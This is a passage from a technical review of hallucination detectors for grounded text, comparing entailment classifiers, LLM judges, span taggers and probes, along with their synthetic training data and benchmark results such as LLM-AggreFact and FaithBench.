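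With a threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly flags the claim about reopening and wrongly flags the claim about the viaduct. Page 2 names the firm but doesn't mention the viaduct, and page 9 connects the firm to the viaduct but not to the footbridge. Neither page supports the claim alone, so both score below the threshold, and the detector uses only the higher score. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) states as a formal result that a checker which scores pieces of evidence separately and keeps the maximum must reject a claim if every individual score is below the threshold, even when the pieces together support it.

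Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured the effect on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from two paragraphs. Kumar turned each question and its correct answer into a statement and used an entailment model to score it against the paragraphs. Scores averaged 0.10 with one of the needed paragraphs and 0.56 with both. A needed paragraph joined to an irrelevant one scored only 0.13, so the extra length doesn't explain the increase. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.10, the model rejected 84% of the paragraphs that contained the answer. Kumar was filtering search results rather than checking generated text, but a detector that follows the chunking rule scores claims in the same way.

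Splitting the viaduct claim could make things worse by turning a false alarm into a possible miss. "A firm is repairing the Millbrook footbridge" and "A firm repaired the Dunmore viaduct" would both pass even if the firms were different. A good split has to name Hallam Engineering, and the splitter can only learn that name from the source. Kumar found something similar with questions. On a dataset that supplies its own sub-questions, those sub-questions raised the AUROC for finding the later paragraphs from 0.55 to 0.84, but ones written by a small language model raised it only to 0.64.

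Taking the maximum can also cause misses, because every chunk is another chance for a false match. If an unsupported claim had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing on each chunk, it would have a 39% chance of passing on at least one of 50 chunks. The rule also ignores contradictions elsewhere in the source. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) addresses this by finding the chunk that most strongly supports the claim and the chunk that most strongly contradicts it, then subtracting one score from the other. It also cuts the source at several scales, so facts split between small chunks may appear together in a larger one.

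### Four ways to score a claim

**Entailment classifiers** estimate the probability that a piece of the source supports a claim. Many also give separate probabilities for contradiction and for neither. They need only the two texts and modest hardware. Faujdar and Kadvani ran one with 184 million parameters on a laptop without a graphics processor, at 3.9 texts per second. Checking the roughly 13,000 claims in *MiniCheck*'s benchmark cost $0.24 with the paper's best small model and $107 with GPT-4. The main weakness of these classifiers is that they accept only short inputs, so long sources have to be split, which causes the chunking problems described above.

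**Prompted judges** are general language models that receive the source, the text and written instructions. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one prompt that has the judge label every sentence, give a short reason and, when the label is "supported", quote an excerpt from the source. A judge can often read a long source in one pass and combine facts from distant parts of it. But it usually needs paid access to a strong model, and its verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions.

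**Span taggers** mark the specific words that the source doesn't support. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes one that reads the source, question and answer together, up to 4,096 tokens. It gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into spans. In the footbridge answer, it should highlight "six months". The answer doesn't need to be split or rewritten first, and the tagger's two versions, with 150 million and 396 million parameters, process about 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor. The larger version has an F1 of 79% for deciding whether an answer contains an error, but only 59% for marking the right characters. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic.

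**Probes** are small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They add little computation if the model is already running. But Faujdar and Kadvani note that methods of this kind need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API don't provide. A hospital that buys finished notes from a vendor, for example, generally can't use a probe. A probe also has to be trained for a particular model, so replacing the model means training a new probe.

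### Turning a score into a verdict

Thresholding converts a score into a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported". Many detectors use a threshold of 0.5 by default, but this may not acceptably balance misses and false alarms. *MiniCheck* reports that small changes to the threshold have little effect on most detectors, because their scores cluster near 0 and 1. Faujdar and Kadvani instead used separate labelled data to find the threshold that maximised sensitivity minus false-alarm rate. This method treats misses and false alarms as equally serious.

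A prompted judge that returns only a label has no visible threshold, but changing its prompt has much the same effect as moving one. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with GPT-4o. With one, it missed 18% of the ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 39% of the grounded ones. With another, it missed 98% and wrongly flagged 1%.

### From claims to the whole text

The last step combines the claim verdicts into one verdict for the whole text. Under the strict rule, a single unsupported claim makes the text unsupported. The footbridge answer correctly fails under this rule, although one of the two flags against it is wrong.

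The more claims a text contains, the more likely a detector is to flag at least one by mistake. Suppose a detector correctly passes 95% of supported claims (95% specificity) and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes every claim in a text with 20 supported claims is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it would wrongly flag about 64% of such texts.

| Supported claims in the text | 95% specificity | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
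|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 4% |

*Share of fully supported texts with at least one flag, if errors are independent.*

In practice, false alarms are likely to cluster. One misread passage can cause several flags in the same text, so more of the other texts go unflagged. The share of clean texts flagged also depends on how many claims the splitter produces. DnD produced almost four times as many as VeriScore. If false alarms were independent, a detector with 95% specificity per claim would flag 40% of clean texts with 10 claims and 85% of those with 37.

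The strict rule can also make a detector look better at catching errors than it is. Suppose one of the 20 claims is unsupported and the detector's sensitivity is 70%. It will flag something in about 89% of such texts, but in many of them it will flag only supported claims. Tests on whole texts should therefore check whether the detector flagged the right claim.

Averaging reduces the effect of a single false alarm but can hide real errors. RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, reports the fraction of claims that the source supports. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a version that weights claims by their type of evidence. A score of 0.80 or more lets the text through, a score from 0.65 up to 0.80 triggers a rewrite, and a lower score triggers a new investigation. With equal weights, a text could pass with 4 of its 20 claims unsupported. Kamelhar's formula multiplies the weight of contradicted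 claims by a factor between 0 and 1, so for the same type of evidence, a contradicted claim never lowers the score more than an unmentioned one and usually lowers it less. That is an odd choice for an audit, where a contradiction is often the more serious error.

### Repeated votes and panels

A judge may give different verdicts on the same claim from one run to the next, so some users run it several times and take the majority verdict. As with human raters, a majority vote improves accuracy only on claims the judge gets right more than half the time. Voting makes the verdicts more consistent, but on claims the judge usually gets wrong, it also makes them wrong more often.

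A panel uses different models because they may make different mistakes. FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard for answers based on a supplied document, began with three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge applies the strict rule to the whole response. To score grounding, the leaderboard calculates the share of responses that each judge accepts and averages the three shares, rather than having the judges vote on each response.

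Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on about 400 responses and chose the prompt with the best macro-F1 for each judge. The published rates work out to these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses missed | Grounded responses flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 of 62 (56%) | 18 of 344 (5%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 of 62 (45%) | 39 of 344 (11%) |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 62 (32%) | 59 of 344 (17%) |

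These rates probably make the judges look a little more accurate than they are, because the same responses were used to choose the prompts and measure the results. Even so, every judge missed about a third or more of the ungrounded responses. Misses and false alarms partly cancel in a leaderboard average, which helps in comparing models but not in identifying which responses are ungrounded. The current version, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, pairs GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the newer test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 42 of the 252 grounded ones.

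Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences to classify as entailment, contradiction or neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per pair. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

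effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

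Some of these shared errors wouldn't matter for a groundedness detector. The models often answered "contradiction" when people chose another label, and when that label was "neither", both answers mean "unsupported". Kohli also deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. But the result doesn't depend on having three labels. The same panel was worth about 2.5 votes on a two-option reasoning task and 2.0 when choosing the better of two responses. Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine gave the same label in the main test, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

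### Judges that favour their own model family

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* leaderboard (2024) used judges from different companies in case a judge gave higher scores to responses from its own model family. Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs.

A simple comparison of this kind can make quality look like bias, since a good model may deserve the higher score it gives itself. The published FACTS scores allow a fairer test, because three of the models both judged responses and had their own judged. On average, they accepted 82.9% of their own responses and 80.9% of one another's. Each model counts equally as judge and as respondent in both averages, so differences in strictness and quality cancel out. The remaining two-point difference is small compared with the difference in strictness between judges. Gemini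 accepted 88.6% of the three models' responses, while GPT-4o accepted 73.9%.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, controlled for quality in the same way, by comparing the support a model's responses got from a judge in their own family with the support they got from other judges. They tested four open-weight families, using judges that picked the better of two responses, and found a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, which remained after they controlled for human judgements of quality. Familiarity may partly explain the advantage, because text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

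The bias may not affect every judge model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral, whereas Awuni and colleagues found a small effect for Llama. Both studies concern scores or preferences for whole responses, so neither shows how many more unsupported claims a judge accepts when a model from its own family wrote the text. Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution, but it won't remove errors that different families share.

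## How judges are prompted and trained

Developers can improve a judge's verdicts by changing its prompt or by training the model on labelled examples. Improving the prompt takes only a few labelled claims, but training takes tens of thousands. People have labelled too few real errors to fill a training set, so developers have other language models write much of the training data.

### Worked examples in the prompt

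A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also contains solved examples. Seo and colleagues put together nine examples: three claims that the source supports, three that it contradicts and three that it neither supports nor contradicts. They had large models draft the reasoning for each example, then checked and edited the drafts. Adding these nine examples to the prompt raised the scores of 11 of the 12 language models they tested.

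They also repeated the test on four models with four other sets of examples. These are the macro-F1 scores on their corrected labels:

| Model | Instructions only | Nine examples | Four other sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 to 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3 to 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5 to 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4 to 75.1 |

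The choice of examples made little difference. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because it is hard to write instructions that cover every edge case.

The examples also made the judges stricter. Of the 159 ambiguous claims, o1 accepted 136 with instructions alone and 96 with the examples, while GPT-4o went from 135 to 98 (counts calculated from the published percentages). Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only 89 with instructions alone, and it seems to be the only model the examples didn't help. Its score on the LLM-AggreFact datasets fell from 88.1 to 86.2. Six of the nine examples showed unsupported claims, which may have led every model to flag more claims. If so, part of the gain comes from a shift in the operating point, and anyone who adds examples to a working judge should measure its miss rate and false-alarm rate again.

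### A rubric for each question

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, September 2026) measured what each part of a prompt contributes. The benchmark has 12,000 questions designed to elicit made-up answers from audio models, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell. Half the questions are about the recording, and half are about related general facts.

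The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a written description of the recording instead of processing the audio. It also reads the question, the model's answer and a rubric for that question, which states what would make an answer hallucinated or grounded. Another language model, MiniMax M3, wrote the rubrics. After finding cases where the judge disagreed with people, the researchers changed how the rubrics were formulated and had MiniMax M3 write them again. Suppose a question asks which violin technique the player uses in a piano recording. A person would call the answer "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" grounded, but it would fail a rubric that accepts only an explicit correction.

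Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 answers. Soi and colleagues started with a basic prompt and added one part at a time, measuring the judge's agreement with these labels after each step:

1. The rubric brought the largest gain.
2. Six labelled examples, three grounded and three hallucinated, brought a further gain.
3. Web search, for the questions about general facts, changed almost nothing.
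4. Clearer decision rules in the prompt brought another distinct gain.

The finished judge agreed with people on 90.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.797. Agreement between people was 4.2 percentage points higher, and their kappa was 0.08 higher.

The gap would probably be wider on new answers, because the researchers revised the rubrics and the prompt using the same labelled answers they later used to score the judge. They also took the six examples from those answers. The annotators could see the rubrics while labelling, so they and the judge applied the same written definition.

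Kappa still varied with wording, from 0.722 to 0.797 across three versions of the rubrics and from 0.741 to 0.797 across three versions of the prompt. Soi and colleagues conclude that the judge is not overly sensitive to wording, but the spread across rubrics is almost as large as the remaining gap to human agreement.

A rubric can be this specific only because the researchers designed the test to provoke a particular error. Someone checking a discharge summary doesn't know where the error will be, but the rubric can still include general rules, such as whether to accept "around 198" for 197.9.

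### How MiniCheck builds its training data

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, generated training data for a detector with a series of rule-based transformations. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to generate much of its training data, which targeted two weaknesses of earlier small detectors. These detectors often overlooked one fact in a claim that contained several, and they struggled when the evidence for a fact was spread over several sentences. Large prompted models also overlook details. Of the 68 model errors that Seo and colleagues confirmed by hand, 32 came from missing a fine detail of the claim and 25 from misreading the evidence.

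The first of *MiniCheck*'s two methods starts from a claim written by a person and builds documents around it. Applied to the footbridge example, it would work like this:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts. One of them might be that the firm repairing the Millbrook footbridge also repaired the Dunmore viaduct.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Hallam Engineering is repairing the Millbrook footbridge" and "Hallam Engineering repaired the Dunmore viaduct in 2019".
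3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one sentence left out. If either sentence about Hallam Engineering is missing, the document no longer supports the fact about the firm. GPT-4 checks that the fact can't be inferred from the other sentence and the other facts, and the researchers keep only the documents that pass.
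5. The researchers merge the facts into every possible smaller claim. Three facts give 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations. A document with a missing sentence supports the combinations that leave out the affected fact, and fails to support the rest.

The same claim therefore appears with one document that supports it and with a very similar one that doesn't, so a model can't learn to tell the two cases apart by checking whether the claim and the document are about the same things.

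The second method starts from documents written by people, because they are less uniform than GPT-4's. The researchers divide a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. They then delete the sentences of a part one at a time and check whether the shortened text still supports each fact in the summary. They also check each summary against the other two parts of the document, which may support it indirectly.

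The training set combined 7,000 examples from each method with 21,000 from ANLI, a public collection of entailment examples that people wrote to fool the models of the time. It included only ANLI examples that had fooled those models. Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% after training on this mixture, compared with 61.4% after training on all 163,000 ANLI examples.

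The researchers also tried two simpler ways of producing synthetic data. In one, they asked GPT-4 directly for a document that supported a claim and one that didn't. In the other, they had errors inserted into summaries. Models trained on this data did poorly at combining facts across sentences, and one did worse than chance. The test examples came from the two elaborate methods, which gave models trained on data from those methods an advantage. But a model trained on data from only one of them also beat all the other detectors on examples from the method it wasn't trained on.

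Bespoke Labs, an AI company, trained the later 7-billion-parameter version on the same mixture of 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones. Seo and colleagues give the two figures the other way round. According to LLM-AggreFact, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the synthetic examples. The company keeps some of its data-selection methods private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the data and how much from the larger model.

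### Evidence spread over several documents

MiniCheck 7B still lagged well behind the best large models on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues made training data for such claims by following a chain of Wikipedia articles. A language model extracted a fact from one article, such as "Computers can execute programs", asked a question about it ("What is a computer program?") and answered it from another article. After several rounds, the model wrote a claim that depended on all the facts. The researchers made unsupported examples by removing some articles or changing a detail in the claim.

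Adding 25,200 multi-step reasoning examples to the 57,000 ANLI examples used to train Llama 3.1 8B raised its macro-F1 from 81.1 to 83.8. Most of the gain was on CoverBench and Hover, the two datasets that require this kind of reasoning.

The data alone may not have been enough. In both runs, the model learned both to give a bare label and to write out its reasoning first, using reasoning that Llama 3.1 405B had written. When the researchers trained it on bare labels only, it scored 80.9, even with the multi-step examples. The fully trained model scored 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning during the test, so training on reasoning seems to have improved its direct answers too. Direct answers cost less because they are much shorter.

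### FaithLens: training a judge to explain its verdict

MiniCheck gives a score but doesn't explain what is wrong with a claim. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its reasoning, a short explanation for the user and then a label. Their public training data, which included *MiniCheck*'s two synthetic sets, had labels but no reasoning or explanations, so they had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, read each document and claim and write the reasoning, an explanation and its own label. A model that supplies training material for another is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student.

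Three filters then removed unsuitable examples and, according to the paper, reduced the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.

The researchers discarded examples where the teacher's label differed from the dataset's, because the teacher's explanation would then support the wrong answer.

**Explanation filter.** This filter uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. They kept an example only if adding the explanation *e* made the correct label *y* less unexpected to the untrained student:

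PPL(y | document, claim, reasoning, e) < PPL(y | document, claim, reasoning)

For the diversity filter, the researchers grouped similar document-claim pairs into K clusters and took the most central pair from each. They then placed the candidate example in the prompt before each of these pairs and kept it if it lowered the perplexity of the correct label for at least half of them. This would tend to remove examples that help with only one kind of claim.

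After fine-tuning the student on what was left, Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers for the same document and claim, and training makes the higher-scoring answers in each group more likely. Each answer earns the sum of three rewards, each of which is 0 or 1:

R = R_label + R_explanation + R_format

The label reward is 1 if the label is correct, and the format reward is 1 if the answer has the required layout. The explanation reward is 1 if an untrained Llama 3.1 8B chooses the correct label when given the document, the claim and the explanation.

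To see what each part contributes, they retrained the judge without it. The explanation score in this table is GPT-4.1's rating of the explanations that came with correct labels:

| Version | Average macro-F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| None of the three filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
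| No initial fine-tuning | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Fine-tuning on labels only | 79.1 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 56.3 | 71.9 |

Filtering as a whole and reinforcement learning affected accuracy the most. The explanation filter and the explanation reward mainly improved the explanations. Each changed accuracy by less than one point, which is too little to be reliable without repeated training runs.

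An explanation that merely states "the document does not support this claim" could lead the untrained model to the right label, and would then get the same explanation reward as one that points to the evidence. FaithLens doesn't seem to rely much on such explanations. When people compared 120 of its explanations with GPT-4o's, they found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

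The label reward penalises a miss and a false alarm equally. That suits a benchmark that weights both classes equally, but a hospital might want training to penalise misses more heavily. Si and colleagues didn't test unequal penalties.

### HalluGuard: learning from better and worse answers

In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, on pairs of answers. They collected 86,024 web documents and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite them in 18 styles and write one claim for each, half of them supported and half not. Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B then judged every claim, and the researchers treated the larger model's answer as the better of the two.

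They dropped pairs in which the large model's label differed from the one the claim's writer intended, which left 83,020. They then kept only the 75,360 pairs in which two other models both preferred the large model's answer. In a blind check of 100 pairs, two annotators chose the same answer in 75, and that answer was the large model's in 71 of the 75.

Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to produce the better answer and less likely to produce the worse one. It raised the model's average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on WiCE, which tests claims from Wikipedia, and by 8.8 on ClaimVerify, which tests answers from search engines. These two account for nearly all of the net gain across the 11 datasets. Accuracy fell on five of the others, including from 64.9% to 61.1% on the CNN news summaries.

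Bergeron and colleagues also report that ordinary fine-tuning, without the worse answers, scored only 48.1%. Comparing against this score probably exaggerates the benefit of using pairs. The score is below chance, and the researchers counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, so the fine-tuned model may have failed partly on format.

### What synthetic training leaves out

FaithLens and HalluGuard both discard examples on which a large model disagrees with the label. This removes mistakes in the labels, but it also removes examples that are simply hard. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, of which 20% are hard, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. The teacher judges 98% of the easy examples correctly and 60% of the hard ones. The filter then has this effect:

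| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Examples | 10,000 | 8,636 |
| Wrong labels | 500 (5%) | 48 (0.6%) |
| Hard examples | 2,000 (20%) | 1,180 (14%) |

The tradeoff can be worthwhile, and the label filter raised average accuracy in the FaithLens ablation. But 40 of the 48 wrong labels that survive belong to hard examples. All 48 survive because the teacher gave the same wrong answer, and the student then learns those answers as correct. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the label filter can keep too many easy examples, which is one reason they added the diversity filter.

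Synthetic claims also seem to be much easier to judge than real ones. In the *HalluGuard* project, Qwen3-32B agreed with the intended label on 96.5% of the synthetic claims, half of which were unsupported, but its balanced accuracy on the human-labelled claims in LLM-AggreFact was 77.6%. Mistakes and ambiguity in the human labels account for some of this gap, but probably not all. A model asked to write an unsupported claim tends to produce a clear error, whereas real errors are often close to what the source states.

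The kind of error can differ too. *MiniCheck*'s synthetic method creates unsupported claims mainly by deleting evidence from the document, so the claim includes something the document no longer supports. A detector trained mostly on such examples may be worse at catching distortions, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations that clinicians often missed in the emergency department trial.

Training sets also contain a much higher share of unsupported claims than most real documents do. *MiniCheck*'s two synthetic sets contain 42% and 65%. This can make a detector overestimate the chance that a claim in a real document is unsupported, and more training on the same mixture won't correct the error. For example, suppose a detector has learned from equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. If only 10% of the claims in an audit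 are unsupported, a claim that the detector rates as 50% likely to be unsupported has a true chance of about 10%.

A student can still become more accurate than its teacher. FaithLens scored 86.4 on a test where its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, scored 84.4. This was possible because the labels used in the filter and the reward came from the datasets, not the teacher. But many of those labels also depend on a model's judgement. GPT-4 judged whether a fact still followed after a sentence was removed, and the researchers assumed that its one-sentence summaries of short passages were correct. If GPT-4 accepts an inference that a clinician would reject, the student learns to accept it too, and comparing more models won't reveal the problem if they also accept the same inference.

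This problem is more serious for clinical and legal text, because readers in those fields have their own standards for what a source supports. HalluGuard's documents come from the open web, and rewriting them as reports or dialogues changes their style without adding the content of a patient record. Bergeron and colleagues describe its performance in specialised domains as uncertain. Claims labelled by clinicians or lawyers would include real errors and reflect the standards of their field, but few organisations can afford tens of thousands of them. Nine examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by four points, so a hospital with a few hundred labelled claims would probably do better to put several in a prompt and keep the rest for testing than to train a judge on them all.

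## What benchmark comparisons with human labels show

Most comparisons between detectors and human labels use one of four benchmarks. LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets of claims and sources. RAGTruth contains texts that six language models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported words marked. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects summaries on which detectors had disagreed. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with human assessors at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search technology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. The track covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found.

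| Benchmark | What people labelled | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Single claims, each against its source | Expert annotators, according to the benchmark's website |
| RAGTruth | Unsupported words in answers, summaries and business descriptions | Human annotators |
| FaithBench | Passages in 750 summaries of 75 articles | 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection |
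| TREC 2024 RAG Track | 10,907 answer sentences, each with a passage it cites | Assessors trained by NIST |

The same detector can score about 80% on one of these benchmarks and 56% on another, so a score means little unless you know which texts people labelled and how.

### LLM-AggreFact before and after cleaning

By 2025, the leading detectors on LLM-AggreFact were almost level. Bergeron and colleagues list these average balanced accuracies, most of them from the public leaderboard:

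| Detector | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 77.6% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 77.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 75.9% |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 74.4% |

Llama 3.1 405B is a hundred times the size of HalluGuard but scored slightly lower. The detectors' scores may be this close because they had reached the limit set by errors in the labels, or because they all failed on the same hard claims.

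Si and colleagues later tested detectors on the same 11 datasets plus Hover, using the labels that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. They also measured the cost of checking 1,200 examples.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 | $14.50 |
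| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 80.7 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |

Better labels explain at most part of the rise from about 77 to between 82 and 86. Much of it seems to come from testing different models, most of them newer. Three detectors appear in both papers' main results, and their scores rose by 3.3 points at most: MiniCheck 7B went from 77.4 to 80.7, Llama 3.1 405B from 74.4 to 75.8, and GPT-4o from 75.9 to 76.1. Two smaller Llama 3.1 models, which Si and colleagues list in a separate comparison, scored lower than before, with the 70B version falling from 75.1 to 70.1 and the 8B version from 70.3 to 56.3. The measure also changed, Hover was added, and Seo and colleagues removed vague claims and balanced the classes before correcting any labels.

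FaithLens's lead over the large models is also less certain than it looks in the table. GPT-4o, given only instructions, scored 83.3 on the cleaned labels in Seo and colleagues' test, seven points more than Si and colleagues found. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.2 in one test and 56.3 in the other, while MiniCheck, which needs no written instructions, scored almost the same in both (81.2 and 80.7). The most likely cause is the prompt, because the two additional datasets in Seo and colleagues' test can't easily explain why GPT-4o's score changed so much and MiniCheck's so little. With nine worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o reached 87.3, higher than any score in the table.

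The 0.3-point gap between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is too small to matter. The cleaned set has fewer than 1,600 examples, so sampling error alone is about one point. FaithLens has a much clearer advantage in price, which is less than a hundredth of GPT-5.2's.

### FaithBench and the choice of examples

Bao and colleagues wanted their annotators to focus on hard cases. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, on summaries by ten language models from Vectara's leaderboard. They kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then dropped those with garbled text or too much sports jargon.

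Two or three annotators marked the suspect passages in each summary and graded each one as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". Unwanted passages were clear errors. Benign passages were not in the article but were acceptable to a reader because common knowledge or logic supported them. Questionable passages were ones people might reasonably disagree about. The annotators worked alone, then discussed their disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it allows for more than two raters. Before the discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Afterwards, it was 0.749 for telling clean summaries from those with unwanted passages.

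The best detector in the original paper was GPT-4o used with RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims. Its balanced accuracy was only 62.3%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 61.2%, and many of the others were within a few points of chance. Most of the detectors' errors were failures to flag summaries that contained unwanted passages. These misses made up more than 70% of the errors for nine of the 13 detectors.

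Benchmarks built from examples on which detectors disagree tend to give those detectors low scores, even if they are accurate overall. Suppose two detectors each label 85% of summaries correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the summaries. Exactly one detector is right in each disagreement, so on a benchmark that keeps only those summaries, each will score 50% on average.

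FaithBench's rule was looser than this, but the three smaller detectors used to help choose the articles still scored between 51% and 53%. Selection can't fully explain these low scores, since AlignScore and the small MiniCheck models weren't used to choose the articles and scored between 50% and 55%. Those models may make the same mistakes as the detectors that were used.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same detectors on FaithBench and on three sets of summaries that nobody had chosen for disagreement:

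| Detector, judging whole summaries | Average balanced accuracy on the three other sets | FaithBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 62.5% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 77.0% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 70.1% | 52.6% |

A FaithBench score is useful for comparing detectors on hard cases, but it is a poor guide to how often a detector will be wrong on an ordinary batch of summaries, most of which are easier.

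The mix of supported and unsupported text matters as well. Take the imaginary detector from the first section, with its sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, and change only the share of claims that are unsupported:

| Measure | 10% unsupported | 50% unsupported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 80% |
| Precision | 44% | 88% |
| Macro-F1 | 73% | 80% |
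| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Balancing the classes doubles this detector's precision, even though the detector itself hasn't changed. Most benchmarks contain far more unsupported text than a careful system produces. Annotators found an unwanted or questionable passage in about two-thirds of FaithBench's summaries, and 35% of the texts in RAGTruth's test set contain an error. The same detector's flags will be wrong much more often in a collection of mostly sound documents.

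### FaithJudge and annotated examples from the same article

Tamber and colleagues also built FaithJudge, a stronger judge for FaithBench. Ten models summarised every article, so FaithJudge's prompt for checking one summary can include the other nine with the annotators' marks and grades. With these examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best ordinary prompt. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted passages (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones (87%).

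Those figures leave out 151 summaries whose labels were benign or questionable. Bao and colleagues had counted benign summaries as supported and questionable ones as unsupported. Applying their rule to FaithJudge's published counts lowers its balanced accuracy to about 78%. Whether such summaries were included probably also explains much of the difference between the two papers' scores for GPT-4o, which were 56.2% in the original study and 62.5% in the later one with nearly the same prompt.

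The annotated summaries probably help because different models make errors about the same parts of an article. Adding more annotated summaries raised FaithJudge's sensitivity considerably and lowered its specificity slightly. The method also improved balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions and from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses.

This works for a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles, but not for a hospital checking a note from a new consultation, because nobody has annotated nine other notes of that consultation.

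### TREC and the conditions of labelling

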